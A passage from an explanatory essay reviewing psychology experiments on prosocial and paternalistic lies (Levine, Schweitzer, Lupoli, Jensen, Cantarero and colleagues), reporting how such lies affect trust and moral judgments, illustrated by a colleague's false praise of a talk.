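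In the Chicago Booth interview *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust*, Levine recalls a lie her mother told about Levine's wedding. Her grandfather wanted to invite friends of his whom she had never met. Her mother promised to leave them off the guest list, then secretly photocopied the invitations and sent them out. None of the friends came, but some sent presents, which revealed the lie. Levine was amused. Somebody who reacted like the participants in Study 4 would happily let her mother organise another party but would check what she said about the guest list.

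Participants relied less on the liar even though the liar had never lied at anyone's expense. A false message in Rely-or-Verify is selfish, since it earns the sender more and leaves the participant with nothing. Participants who verified apparently took kind lies as a sign that the person might tell other kinds of lies too, although someone who lies to help strangers might seem unlikely to cheat one for 75 cents. But two of the lies had also earned the liar money, and every liar had told both types, so we cannot tell whether four purely altruistic lies would have reduced reliance as much.

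The honest sender's record was unusually good evidence for this decision, because participants had seen that person turn down an extra 50 cents in one round and 25 cents in another to avoid lying. The share who relied on the liar, 37%, was close to the 40% benchmark and slightly above the 31% who relied on an unknown sender in the pilot, and neither difference is statistically significant. The truth-teller's 57% was well above both. On these figures, the 20-point gap arose because people believed the honest sender more than a stranger, not because they believed the kind liar less. The comparison with the pilot is loose, however, because the pilot took place in a laboratory and Study 4 online.

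In the interview, Levine goes further, saying that any lie harms integrity-based trust and that "there's always some cost." Study 4 supports this when the liar is compared with someone who has a record of telling the truth. It doesn't show that after catching Joe in one kind lie, Bob would believe him less than he would believe a new colleague.

The type of game also affected how kind the two senders seemed. Participants in the trust game rated the liar as more benevolent than the truth-teller (4.72 against 4.16). In Rely-or-Verify, the liar was rated 4.30 and the truth-teller 4.46, with no reliable difference. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that needing accurate information in that game may have made honesty seem kind. Similarly, Bob may see Joe's praise as generous when he wants comfort, but less generous when he needs to know whether the talk is ready for a client.

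Comparisons between the games call for some caution because the comprehension test for Rely-or-Verify was harder and more people failed it. In the end, 262 people played the trust game and 195 played Rely-or-Verify. The Rely-or-Verify players may have been more careful on average, but this shouldn't much affect the comparison between the liar and the truth-teller within each game.

### What these games leave out

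As in section 2, participants knew exactly why the sender had lied, whereas Joe can't show Bob his motives so clearly. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that people sometimes suspect selfish motives behind kind acts, and they give the example of a husband who tells his wife that she looks great in an unflattering dress. The lie may seem kind if they are on holiday and she has no other dress with her, but much less so if she could easily change and he is merely impatient. A recipient who thinks the lie was selfish will treat the liar as selfish, and selfish liars did worst of all in Studies 3a and 3b.

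The lies in these games also gained people money, whereas many everyday prosocial lies protect feelings. The researchers think their results could understate the effect of prosocial lies on trust as easily as overstate it. A lie that spares someone's feelings may seem more innocent, and people may be especially grateful for a lie that saves them from a loss. However, the researchers also cite Wang and Murnighan (2013), who found that people can see little benevolence in some lies told to help others, such as a lie to a medical patient.

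All the players were strangers, and each participant had only one brief interaction with the sender. Even the habitual liar in Study 4 had told each recipient only one lie. Colleagues and couples have a history, and they have to keep interpreting what the other person says. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that kind lies may help most early in a relationship, when people want emotional security, and that honesty may later become the better sign of closeness. None of their experiments followed a relationship over time.

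In later work with colleagues, *Benevolent friends and high integrity leaders* (Moore, Lewis and colleagues, 2023), they asked which kind of partner people prefer when kindness and principle conflict. In one example, a supervisor named Kevin must decide whether to follow company rules and dock the pay of an employee who came in late after caring for an elderly parent. Across five experiments, people leaned towards the kinder partner in small, close and equal relationships, and towards the more principled one in large, distant or hierarchical ones. Moore and colleagues explain this by the risk that a kind person will help somebody else. A friend will probably be kind to you, but a manager may help a favourite instead.

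Two strangers in a money game are equals in a pair but have no emotional tie, and these features have opposite effects. These experiments measured preferences for partners, not trust after a lie, and Kevin's dilemma involves no lie. Still, they give a reason to expect that Joe's habit of kind lying would hurt him more if he became Bob's manager than if they became friends.

People may also doubt a kind person's word, such as a gentle reviewer's praise, without having caught that person in a lie. Lupoli, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A conflict of values*, ran five experiments with 1,744 people, using money games, vignettes and workplace decisions. Seeming compassionate raised trust in a person's benevolence. It also raised trust in their integrity, except when benevolence and integrity conflicted, where it lowered that trust. The last experiment linked this drop to a belief that compassionate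 people put kindness ahead of principle. Moore and colleagues report that participants expected such people to tell more prosocial lies. In Study 4, people had made the reverse inference, from lies to kindness.

The split also appears when people choose who will give feedback. In Cantarero and Białek's second study, participants preferred to get their own feedback from an honest person rather than from someone who adapted it to how well the recipient takes criticism. They were more willing to choose an adaptable person or a liar for somebody else if the recipient handled criticism badly. Someone who asks for feedback is in much the same position as a player in Rely-or-Verify, because feedback they can't believe is of little use to them.

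Lies about the speaker's own feelings may work differently. *Fibbing about your feelings* (Levine and Wald, 2020) reports six experiments, some of them face to face, on people who pretended to be happy at work while going through personal hardship. Those who pretended were more likely to be hired. Such a lie protects the speaker at least as much as the listener, and the speaker isn't guessing whether the listener would be better off not knowing something about themselves, so we can learn little from these experiments about how Bob would react to Joe.

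Finally, a lie may affect trust in people who had nothing to do with it. Gawn and Innes (2018), in *Do Lies Erode Trust?*, had people play Gneezy's deception game and then a trust game with different players. Hearing a lie in the first game made people less trusting and less trustworthy in the second. The design controlled for the lie's effects on earnings, mood and beliefs about how honest the other participants were in general. The result is close to Augustine's fear that lies would make it harder for people to trust one another at all. But Gneezy built the game around lies that cost the recipient money, and people who discover a kind lie may not become as suspicious of strangers.

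## When recipients resent a lie told for their benefit

In the money games described so far, the lie clearly helped the recipient, but Joe can't be sure that Bob would rather have praise than criticism. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) ran seven studies with 2,260 people to see how recipients judge a liar who had to guess what was good for them. Recipients tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, a lie that clearly left them better off, but they thought much worse of a liar who had guessed that the lie would help.

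### A game in which the liar has to guess

The researchers adapted the coin game from section 3 and made every participant a recipient. If a recipient picked the side the coin had landed on, the result was Option A, and otherwise it was Option B. As before, recipients saw what the sender had known, including the two options, only after picking.

The sender's pay was the same either way. From Study 2 onwards, Lupoli and his co-authors told participants this explicitly, in case anyone suspected a hidden profit. The researchers deceived participants about the senders, who didn't exist; a computer generated their messages. They did pay the prize to one randomly chosen person in each game.

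The two options differed in kind:

| Study | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 50% chance of $1 | A 25% chance of $2.25 |
| 2 | A lottery ticket for a $25 McDonald's gift card | A lottery ticket for a $25 Whole Foods gift card |
| 3 and 4 | A lottery ticket for $10 now | A lottery ticket for $30 in three months |
| 5 | A lottery ticket for $17.50 now | A lottery ticket for $30 in three months |

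Pilot groups found the options in each pair about equally attractive on average, but individual tastes differ. Someone with a bill due tomorrow may prefer $10 now to $30 in three months. A sender who lies to swap one prize for the other is guessing which one the recipient prefers. In Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, Levine compares this to choosing between false praise, which feels good now, and honest criticism, which hurts now but may help later.

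The researchers swapped the two options for half the participants, so that lies and truths led to each prize equally often. If recipients judged liars more harshly, it could not be because liars delivered worse prizes.

Studies 1 and 3 also included unequivocal prosocial lies, which earned the recipient two tickets for a lottery when the truth would have earned one ticket for the same lottery. Two tickets are better than one whatever a person's tastes, so the sender didn't have to guess which outcome the recipient would prefer.

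To check whether paternalistic lies are well meant, the researchers put 148 other people in the sender's position, and 44 of them lied. On a seven-point scale, these liars gave an average of 5.32 to the statement that they had chosen the message they believed was in the recipient's best interest. Their answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.18), so some of them must have had another motive or none in particular, and a recipient would have been right to doubt their kindness.

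### The same lie with a different prize

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 192 people, whose average age was 20. Studies 2 and 3 were online, with 189 and 534 people. After learning the truth, recipients rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7:

| Study | What the lie did | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added a second ticket | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| 1 | Swapped one gamble for another | 4.94 | 3.62 |
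| 2 | Swapped one gift card for another | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| 3 | Added a second ticket | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| 3 | Swapped an earlier prize for a later one, or the reverse | 5.40 | 3.67 |

When the sender had to guess, lying lowered the rating by 1.3 to 1.8 points, more than one standard deviation in every study. Lies that added a ticket raised it slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.06 in Study 1). The difference in recipients' feelings was clearer in Study 3, where those who got a second ticket through a lie felt happier and more grateful than those who got one ticket through the truth (4.60 against 3.59). After a lie that only swapped the prizes, the average was 3.06, compared with 5.28 after the truth.

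About half of this reversal comes from higher ratings of honest senders. In Study 1, their ratings rose from 3.99 when honesty lost the recipient a ticket to 4.94 when it did no clear harm. Liars' ratings fell by a similar amount, from 4.54 to 3.62. The figures for Study 3 are similar. So part of what looks like anger at paternalism is a better opinion of people who tell the truth when doing so causes no clear harm.

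In Study 1, recipients also rated the paternalistic lie as more deceptive than the unequivocal one (6.05 against 5.03), though both were false statements about a coin. Adjusting for this difference did not remove the reversal in the moral ratings.

Recipients may also have given low ratings because the lie seemed pointless, since the sender had nothing to gain and only replaced one prize with another of roughly equal value. In section 2, observers gave similarly low moral ratings to senders whose lies helped nobody, although the rating scales and the judges differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, some recipients may have disliked an unexplained lie without feeling that anyone was trying to manage them. The later studies in which the liar gives a reason are better evidence of how people react to paternalism itself.

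### Three complaints

Lupoli and his co-authors expected recipients to object on three grounds and tested each with a single statement. Recipients in Study 3 rated whether the sender had tried to do what he or she thought was best for them, had violated their autonomy, and had been wrong about which outcome they wanted. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the lie's effect on moral ratings was associated with each answer.

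Doubt about the sender's intentions was associated with the largest share. A paternalistic lie lowered belief in the sender's good intentions by 1.85 points, while an unequivocal one raised it by 1.32. The researchers had predicted this doubt for two reasons. People are poor at imagining what others know, so a recipient who would have preferred the truth may assume that the sender knew this and lied anyway. Most people have also been hurt by selfish lies, which makes them wary of any lie whose benefit isn't obvious.

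A paternalistic lie lowered the sender's moral rating by 1.73 points, and recipients' doubt that the sender meant well accounted for somewhere between 0.62 and 1.06 of those points. But the moral rating was based on how caring, benevolent, empathic and selfish the sender seemed. Those judgments overlap with judgments of the sender's intentions, so the result probably exaggerates the role of intentions.

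The second complaint was that the sender had violated the recipient's autonomy. Paternalistic lies raised agreement with this complaint by a full point, while unequivocal lies had no detectable effect. The perceived violation accounted for between 0.10 and 0.28 points of the drop in moral rating.

It isn't clear what freedom these recipients had lost. Recipients with an honest sender couldn't choose between the prizes either, since recipients learned about the options only afterwards. The lie did give them a false belief about a coin and influence whether they picked heads or tails. The researchers suggest that people may value the freedom to see the world undistorted, which is close to the broader idea of autonomy in section 1's example of the widow. But recipients who got a second ticket held the same kind of false belief and did not complain of it. Either a clear benefit makes people stop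 caring about this freedom, as the researchers propose, or recipients who were already annoyed agreed with a statement that sounded like an accusation.

The third complaint was that the sender had misjudged what the recipient wanted. Recipients' agreement with this complaint rose by 1.33 points after a paternalistic lie, which accounted for between 0.05 and 0.21 points of the drop in moral rating. This is the most surprising of the three results because the researchers had swapped the prizes for half the participants, so liars should have got recipients their favourite prize about as often as truth-tellers did. Recipients may have assumed that anyone who lied to them had misjudged their preferences, or the lie may have changed how much they liked the prize.

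These complaints partly match the reasons philosophers give for why lying in general is wrong. Joseph Millum, a philosopher who has written about the lies parents tell their children, sorts the reasons contemporary writers give into bad consequences, breaches of trust and interference with autonomy. Recipients also complain about interference with their autonomy, and misjudging their preferences is a kind of bad consequence. Their doubts about the liar's intentions fit less neatly, because someone can breach trust while meaning well.

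### Getting the right prize from a liar

Study 4 tested whether recipients object only because the lie brought them a prize they didn't want. Before coming to the laboratory, participants said whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months, and they later played the coin game for those prizes. This time the sender's message alone determined the prize, so nobody could change the result by ignoring it. Of the 223 people in the final sample, 119 happened to get the prize they had said they preferred.

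The researchers asked how satisfied recipients were with the prize, again on a seven-point scale:

| | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| Got the preferred prize | about 6.1 | 5.30 |
| Got the other prize | 4.75 | about 4.0 |

(The article reports two of these averages directly. The approximate ones follow from its overall averages and group sizes.)

Recipients were about 0.8 points less satisfied after a lie, whether or not they got the prize they preferred. They were also less satisfied with the same prize. Satisfaction with the $30 prize was 4.73 after a lie and 5.71 after the truth, and satisfaction with the $10 prize was 4.56 after a lie and 5.28 after the truth. A further experiment with more than twice as many people produced the same findings.

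Recipients who got the prize they wanted through a lie were less satisfied than those who got it honestly, so the way they got it mattered to them. Which prize they got mattered more. Getting the preferred prize added about 1.4 points to satisfaction, and those who got it through a lie were, if anything, more satisfied than those who got the other prize honestly (5.30 against 4.75, p = 0.06).

"Resentment" may be too strong a word for what Study 4 found, since recipients who got their preferred prize from a liar were still fairly pleased with it. The researchers did not ask for moral ratings in this study, so we don't know whether recipients thought better of a liar who guessed right than of one who guessed wrong.

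Lupoli and his co-authors explain the lost satisfaction with reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the theory, people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom push back by thinking badly of that person and liking the imposed option less. The low moral ratings in the first three studies fit the first prediction, and the results of Study 4 fit the second.

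However, honest senders in Study 4 also imposed a prize. Recipients had no choice of prize either way, so if reactance explains the difference, they must have been reacting to the loss of a true belief. A simpler possibility is that being lied to put people in a bad mood, which led them to rate everything connected with the game lower. Letting recipients swap prizes would have helped to show whether their preferences had really changed.

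The researchers also drew on the theory of procedural justice, which comes largely from workplace studies. Employees care much more about whether a process was fair when they dislike its outcome, such as their pay, than when they like it. The researchers reasoned that recipients would likewise overlook a lie that clearly improved their position, but would focus on the dishonesty when the benefit was debatable. Studies 1 and 3 fit this prediction.

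Study 4 does not fit well with the theory that a good outcome makes people overlook an unfair process. If the theory is right, a lie should have bothered recipients less when it brought them the prize they preferred, but it lowered their satisfaction by the same amount whether or not they got that prize. The researchers conclude from the contrast between the two kinds of lie that their results support the theory, and they do not discuss the problem that Study 4 poses for it. However, the study can't rule the theory out. By a rough calculation, the sampling error on the difference between the two drops in satisfaction is about 0.7 points either way, so a lie could have bothered people half as much when they got what they wanted.

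What the liar knew may explain why the results differ. A sender who lied to get someone a second ticket knew that the recipient would be better off, while a sender in Study 4 who lied and delivered the preferred prize had only guessed correctly. Recipients may excuse a lie when the liar had good reason to expect it to help, but be much less forgiving when the liar guessed and happened to be right. If so, Bob might find that Joe's false praise was just what he needed and still mind that Joe lied without knowing it would help.

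### Saying that one meant well

When Bob finds out, Joe will probably say that he was only trying to help. Study 5 tested a version of this defence on 528 people. Half of them received a personal note with the sender's report about the coin: "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The sender had a chance of winning a $10 bonus, and recipients could act on their feelings by cutting it by any whole number of dollars, without keeping the money.

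On average, recipients took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers. Both averages are low and the amounts varied greatly, which suggests that many recipients took little or nothing while a few took a lot. Punishing was free, so the study can't show whether anyone would have given up their own money to punish a liar. Recipients also had no way to reward a sender.

The note raised recipients' moral rating of the liar from 4.31 to 4.74, a little under half of the way to the 5.28 that honest senders averaged. It had no detectable effect on how much recipients took from a liar, or on how happy and grateful they felt.

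Chicago Booth's publicity article, *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, makes the explanatory note look less effective than it was. It reports that recipients were equally unhappy and equally sceptical with or without the note, and quotes Levine as saying that they "simply did not believe the word" of paternalistic liars. But across liars and truth-tellers together, the note raised belief in the sender's good intentions from 4.93 to 5.34, and it also improved the liar's moral rating. Recipients apparently believed the liar a little more but felt no better about the lie.

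Even among recipients who got the note, however, those who had been lied to were about half a point less convinced that the sender had meant well than those who had been told the truth. They were also still more likely to say that the sender had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. Nothing in the note gave them a reason to withdraw either complaint, and it included an admission that the sender had acted on a guess.

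The note also came earlier than an ordinary excuse would. Recipients read it with the false report, before they knew the report was false, whereas Joe would be explaining himself after Bob had caught him. An explanation given before anyone complains might seem more sincere, but a friendly note attached to a lie may look like part of the deception once the truth comes out.

Study 6 looked at explanations given after the lie. The researchers asked 388 people to imagine themselves in three situations, including the one with Nick and the speech from section 1. In another, a friend named Jill says the salad is the best thing on the menu at her favourite restaurant, and you later learn that she likes the double cheeseburger best. In the third, a doctor tells you that your dying spouse may soon qualify for an experimental treatment, even though the doctor knows your spouse is too ill for it. Half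 the participants also read that the liar had explained the motive. Jill, for instance, said she had wanted you to eat healthily.

For paternalistic lies, the explanation raised the average moral rating from 3.89 to 4.08, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and had no detectable effect on how people expected to feel. These explanations gave specific, believable reasons, so the lies can't have seemed pointless in the way a lie about a coin might, but the explanations still had little effect.

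A liar's account of his own motives is hard to trust because he has just lied. In Study 7, the researchers therefore had the story's narrator state the motive as a fact. The 206 participants read about the doctor, a financial advisor who falsely tells a client that he doesn't qualify for a risky fund, and a local official who denies a security threat he knows is real. In one version, the narrator added that the liar was sincerely trying to do what he thought was best, while the other version gave no motive.

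Knowing the motive raised the liars' average moral rating from 3.53 to 3.76. Ratings rose for the advisor and the official, but there was no detectable difference for the doctor, perhaps because readers already assumed that a doctor who gives false hope means well. As the researchers expected, knowing the motive did not significantly change what people thought about autonomy or about whether the liar had judged their wishes correctly.

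This is better evidence for the role of intentions than the mediation analysis, because the researchers changed what participants knew about the motive. Belief in the liar's good intentions rose by half a point, and the moral rating rose by about a quarter of a point. The ratio was similar in Study 3, where each additional point of belief was associated with a moral rating about 0.58 points higher.

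Still, these liars' average rating stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, even when the narrator vouched for their good intentions. This may be partly because participants did not fully believe the narrator, since they rated the liars' good intentions at only 4.68 out of 7. But people can also believe that an official meant well and still think he had no right to decide whether they were told about a threat. The study included no honest official for comparison, so we can't say how much of the lie's damage to the liars' ratings was undone by the stated motive.

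### Whether a stranger makes it worse

The games may exaggerate resentment because the liar is an anonymous stranger, who can't know whether you want $10 now or $30 later and has done you no past kindness that might offset the lie. The researchers suggest that people may be less hostile to a paternalistic lie from someone close, whom they trust to know what they want.

In Study 6, Nick, Jill and the doctor had each known the participant for about six months, but the scenarios differed in whether the participant had ever discussed their preferences with them. Participants gave an average rating of 4.54 to liars who knew their preferences and 3.99 to liars who didn't. They also expected to feel happier and more grateful towards the informed liar (3.81 against 2.83). Participants therefore still judged the two kinds of lie differently when they were acquainted with the liar.

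The difference of 0.55 points in Study 6 is about half the corresponding gap in Study 3, which gives the reply some support. But each person in Study 6 rated three stories, and averaging those ratings made scores vary less from person to person. Measured in standard deviations, the gap was larger in Study 6 (0.83 against 0.66). These comparisons can't settle whether acquaintance reduces resentment. Testing that would require keeping the liar's knowledge the same and varying only how close the liar is to the recipient, which Lupoli and his co-authors leave to future research.

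The average of 3.99 for an uninformed acquaintance is also almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so people did not condemn these liars. Because Study 6 had no version in which Nick or Jill told the truth, it shows only that people prefer an informed liar to an uninformed one. Perhaps they would have rated an honest Nick higher than either.

The games could also understate resentment because their senders had no stake in the lie. A colleague who praises a weak talk also spares himself an awkward conversation. The researchers expect recipients to judge a lie more harshly when they suspect a motive like that, and Bob would have good reason to suspect it.

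### What a liar can know

In Study 6, the informed liars knew different kinds of things about your preferences. In the doctor's story, you and your spouse had told the doctor that you would rather stay hopeful than have complete honesty, which comes close to giving permission to lie. Jill knew only that you wanted to lose weight and avoid temptation, and she could have helped with that by recommending the salad without calling it her favourite. The higher ratings for informed liars therefore don't show that people want others to lie to them whenever a lie would serve their goals.

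People can judge a lie very differently depending on whether it suits the recipient. In the study of the two cooks, Cantarero and Białek found that observers rated feedback as much less harmful when the person giving it lied only to Amy, who takes criticism badly, than when they lied only to Kate (3.16 against 4.47). Observers also rated the person who lied only to Amy as more trustworthy (4.19 against 3.38). But the person who lied only to Kate also told Amy a painful truth, which may explain the worse ratings more than the needless lie does.

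People deciding whether to lie also consider what the recipient is like. Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) asked 455 people to choose between a blunt truth and a kind lie about a stranger's badly made dish. Participants were most inclined to give false praise when the stranger cared about cooking and was very sensitive to criticism. But someone who cares about cooking also has more use for accurate criticism, so recipients may resent these lies most if they discover them.

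Sensitivity to criticism is also a weak guide to whether a person wants to hear it. In Cantarero and Białek's second study, 52% of participants choosing a critic for somebody who takes failure badly still picked the consistently honest one, compared with 59% of those choosing for themselves.

Someone considering a well-meant lie could first find out how the truth would affect the other person, but people may trust them less for doing so. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared people who checked this first with people who simply told the truth. Across five main experiments, participants judged those who checked to be less ethical and trusted them less. The researchers think checking signals a willingness to lie, and that people would rather rule out harmful lies than leave room for helpful ones. Even someone who checks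 with good intentions may misjudge whether the recipient could learn from the truth, or may discover that they could gain from a selfish lie.

The preference for people who don't look weakened when participants could be certain that looking would not lead to a harmful lie. This suggests that Joe would do better to ask openly, well before any particular talk, how Bob likes to receive feedback. Bob could then decide whether he wanted encouragement, and whether it could include things Joe didn't believe.

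## Vignettes and surveys on which lies people want to be told

For *Community standards of deception* (2022), Levine asked hundreds of people which lies they would accept. She collected cases in which people think lying is right, looked for what the cases had in common, and tested the pattern in experiments.

Most people thought a lie to spare someone's feelings was justified only if the truth would also be of little use. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine says that about 75% of her participants justified deception in this way. Her theory of unnecessary harm, introduced in section 1, therefore depends on both how much pain the truth would cause when told and how much it would later help the recipient learn, grow or change their behavior.

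### Pain and usefulness

In one experiment, Levine varied the two quantities separately and asked observers whether lying or telling the truth was more ethical. Jensen and colleagues report the percentages. The table's examples apply Levine's four conditions to Bob's talk.

| Bob's situation | Pain of the truth | Usefulness of the truth | Observers who thought lying more ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
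| Takes criticism badly, will never present again | High | Low | 66.7% |
| Takes criticism badly, can still rework the talk | High | High | 10.9% |
| Takes criticism well, will never present again | Low | Low | 19.0% |
| Takes criticism well, can still rework the talk | Low | High | 6.0% |

Only 6% of observers supported lying when the truth was useful and painless. Support was about 11% when the truth was useful but painful, and 19% when it was painless but useless. It rose to two-thirds when the truth was both painful and useless, so observers seem to have wanted both conditions met before preferring a lie.

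Jensen and her co-authors found a weaker version of the same pattern in a vignette about an employee in a badly fitting suit who asks a colleague how he looks just before an important presentation. Among participants who judged two versions of the story, 55% thought it more ethical to tell him the suit was fine when he had no other suit to change into, while 78% thought it more ethical to tell him the truth when he could change.

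People disagreed more than those majorities suggest. Of those who judged both versions, 40% favoured the truth both times and 16% favoured the lie both times. The reported percentages imply that only about 39% judged as the theory predicts, favouring the lie when Bob was stuck with the suit and the truth when he wasn't. Joe can't assume that Bob is one of them, since Bob is about as likely to favour the truth in both cases.

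### Eight situations in which most people approve

Levine sorted the cases she collected into eight "community standards of deception", which she describes as rules that most people follow and recognise once they hear them stated. According to Chicago Booth, the majority of respondents agreed that lying was ethical in each of these situations:

- The recipient is emotionally fragile, for example just after a death in the family.
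- The recipient is close to death.
- The truth would confuse the recipient, who may have dementia or be drunk.
- The lie saves the recipient from losing face in public.
- The recipient needs to concentrate on something important.
- The matter is subjective, such as whether a soup tastes good.
- The matter is trivial.
- The recipient has no control over the matter, like the employee with only one suit.

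"The majority" can mean just over half. In one of Levine's vignettes, a manager has a list of employees who will lose their jobs within the next month. An employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When the employee was getting married the next day, the figure rose to 52%.

The wedding more than doubled approval, but the truth could still help the employee, who might spend less on the honeymoon or start looking for work. Levine says that in cases like this the hurtful truth is best saved for later, so people are really approving of a delay. The manager might get the same delay by saying that he can't discuss the reorganisation until Monday, although a nervous employee could guess what that meant. The employee will also find out about the lie within a month, and may then put very little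 trust in the manager's reassurances, if people react as they did to the habitual liar in section 3.

The standard for trivial matters is hard to reconcile with the four-way experiment, where only 19% preferred a lie when the truth was neither painful nor useful. The wording of the question may explain the difference, since someone can think a trivial lie acceptable without thinking it more ethical than the truth. Or people may have been thinking of trivial lies that spared somebody a small embarrassment, in which case the truth would have hurt a little.

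### Whether recipients agree

Levine also asked some participants to take the liar's position, some the recipient's and some an observer's. In all three groups, a majority endorsed lying when the truth would cause great immediate pain and have little lasting value. She told Chicago Booth that much research, including her own, has found lies that liars think are acceptable and recipients don't. Recipients resent lies based on guesses (section 4), but they seem to agree with liars much more when everyone can see that the truth would only hurt.

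Some participants described lies they would want to be told. One said that if a negligent driver had killed their dog, they would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep. Another wanted to hear that a loved one had died peacefully, however they had really died, because otherwise "I would feel impotent and useless and regret knowing the truth." These participants would side with the police officers in section 1 who told a widow that her husband died instantly.

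However, they compared the two accounts knowing both, which the widow could not do. They also decided for themselves that the truth would be useless. The dog's owner could have reported the driver or asked for compensation, and another owner might have wanted to. A parent who told the peaceful version would have made that decision for the owner.

A third participant would want friends to be honest about an outfit before a night out, but not once everyone was at the bar. Levine says she and her husband have a similar unwritten rule. She wants his real opinion at home, where she can change clothes, but wants to hear that she looks beautiful when they are out.

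A rule like this removes much of the guesswork, but if both of them know that he will praise her outfit whenever they are out, she learns nothing about the outfit from his praise. He may not even be lying by the definition in section 1, since he isn't trying to mislead her. If Bob agreed to a similar rule with Joe, he could take Joe's praise as affection but not as reassurance about the talk.

### What the liar has to guess

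Readers of a vignette know things that a real liar has to guess, such as that the employee has no other suit, or that the truth will hurt and can't help. Joe has to estimate how much the criticism would hurt Bob and what Bob could do with it, and he has a motive to get both wrong, because lying would spare him an awkward conversation. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which people overestimated the harm of honest feedback and underestimated its benefits. Someone who made both mistakes would see unnecessary harm in many truths that the recipient would have wanted to hear. So people who agree with the rule in a survey may not welcome the lies others tell them while trying to follow it.

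People may also apply the rule differently when they have to deliver the bad news themselves. Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022), in *I Like the Food You Made!*, put participants in that position in the experiment on badly made dishes from section 4. Participants read that the cook would see their answer, and the researchers described the cook in one of four ways:

| The cook | Participants who chose the lie |
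|---|---|
| Wants to improve, handles failure well | 36% |
| Doesn't want to improve, handles failure well | 40% |
| Doesn't want to improve, handles failure badly | 50% |
| Wants to improve, handles failure badly | 59% |

Drawing on Levine's theory, the researchers expected participants to lie most to sensitive cooks (those who handled failure badly) who had no wish to improve, since criticism would hurt them without helping them. Instead, participants lied most to sensitive cooks who did want to improve, though the nine-point gap could be due to chance, with only about 114 people in each group. Overall, participants lied about as often to cooks who wanted to improve (47%) as to those who didn't (45%). The cook's sensitivity mattered more, raising the share of lies from 38% to 55%.

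Participants recognized the false praise as a lie. On a seven-point scale of how much each statement was a lie, they rated the praise 5.40 on average and the criticism 2.31. The researchers suggest that participants may have hoped praise would keep a discouraged cook going. Another possibility is that, outside Levine's experiments, more useful criticism tends to be more painful, because criticism hurts more when it concerns something the recipient cares about. If so, people may be most tempted to protect recipients from honest criticism when it would help them most.

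### Why people admire someone who doesn't check

People think less of those who learn about the recipient's situation before answering (section 4), even though much depends on that situation. Jensen and her colleagues gave another group the vignette about the suit without saying whether the employee could change. Only 29% thought the most ethical choice was to find out first. A majority (58%) thought the colleague should just say that the suit was inappropriate, and 13% thought he should say it was fine.

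This is odd because 44% of the people who judged both versions gave different answers depending on whether the employee could change his suit. If the right answer depends on that fact, and asking has no downside, we would expect about 44% to recommend asking. The result was similar when the same people judged the known and unknown cases, so participants hadn't just failed to think of the possibilities.

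Jensen and her co-authors call their explanation moral error avoidance. People would rather rule out harmful lies than leave room for kind ones, because they consider telling a harmful lie much worse than failing to tell a kind one.

The researchers cite Levine and Schweitzer's game from section 2, where only the selfish lie led to a moral rating clearly below the midpoint of the scale.

A rough calculation with the ratings from that game shows how lopsided they are. Telling a kind lie in place of a hurtful truth gains 4.80 − 4.31 = 0.49 points. Telling a harmful lie in place of a helpful truth loses 5.59 − 3.16 = 2.43 points, about five times as much. Suppose the truth is equally likely to help or to hurt, and someone who checks always tells the kind lie when the truth would hurt. If *e* is the chance that this person lies when the truth would have helped, checking and plain honesty come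 out equal when

0.49 = 2.43*e*, so *e* ≈ 0.20.

Checking is better on average than plain honesty only if the chance of a harmful lie is below one in five. That threshold is only an illustration, because the calculation assumes that ratings of character can be added up, and the ratings come from a game in which the harmful choices also paid the sender more.

### What observers expect from people who check

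Jensen and colleagues tested the theory with a coin game. A player flips a coin and reports the result, and the report either gives another person a dollar or takes one away. The player doesn't know whether the truth will help or hurt, and both are equally likely. The player can report the result straight away or first find out which report would help.

In one experiment, 240 people learned that a player had either told the truth without checking or asked to see the payments first. They then estimated how much money was in a jar and could revise the estimate after getting that player's advice. On average, they moved 68% of the way towards the advice if the player hadn't checked, compared with 52% if the player had. They also rated the player who hadn't checked as more moral (4.37 against 4.06), but their answers to a direct question about trustworthiness didn't reliably differ.

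Participants never saw what the player who checked went on to do, so they had to imagine it. In the next experiment, with 450 people, the researchers asked them to predict it and then compared their predictions with the behaviour of 154 real players who had seen the payments:

| After seeing the payments | Observers' prediction | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| Lied when the truth would have hurt | 48% | 45% |
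| Lied when the truth would have helped | 25% | 1% |

Observers estimated the rate of kind lies almost correctly but greatly overestimated the rate of harmful ones, guessing 25% when only one player in 78 told one. Their guess is above the rough threshold of 20% calculated earlier, so on these figures their suspicion of people who check is fairly reasonable given what they believe, although the real rate is far below the threshold. However, the real players had nothing to gain by hurting anyone. Joe does gain from a convenient lie, so observers might be more accurate about him.

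The strongest evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that removed the risk of checking the payments leading to harm. Players who wanted to base their report on the payments could commit in advance to whichever report would help the other person. Observers rated players who did this as moral as those who told the truth without checking (5.34 each). When the game didn't include the commitment, they rated the honest players higher (5.41 to 4.69). More people failed the comprehension test when the game included the commitment, so the remaining participants may have been unusually careful. But across 13 of the researchers' studies, the preference for telling the truth without checking was moderate (about half a standard deviation) when checking could lead to harm and absent when it couldn't.

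Fear of harmful lies may not be the whole explanation. In two of the experiments, observers also thought slightly less of players whom they expected to tell kind lies more often in general. That effect was only about a quarter as strong as that of expected harmful lies, but the theory doesn't obviously explain it. Some participants may just dislike lying, as those in section 2 seemed to when a lie helped nobody.

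### The adaptable critic

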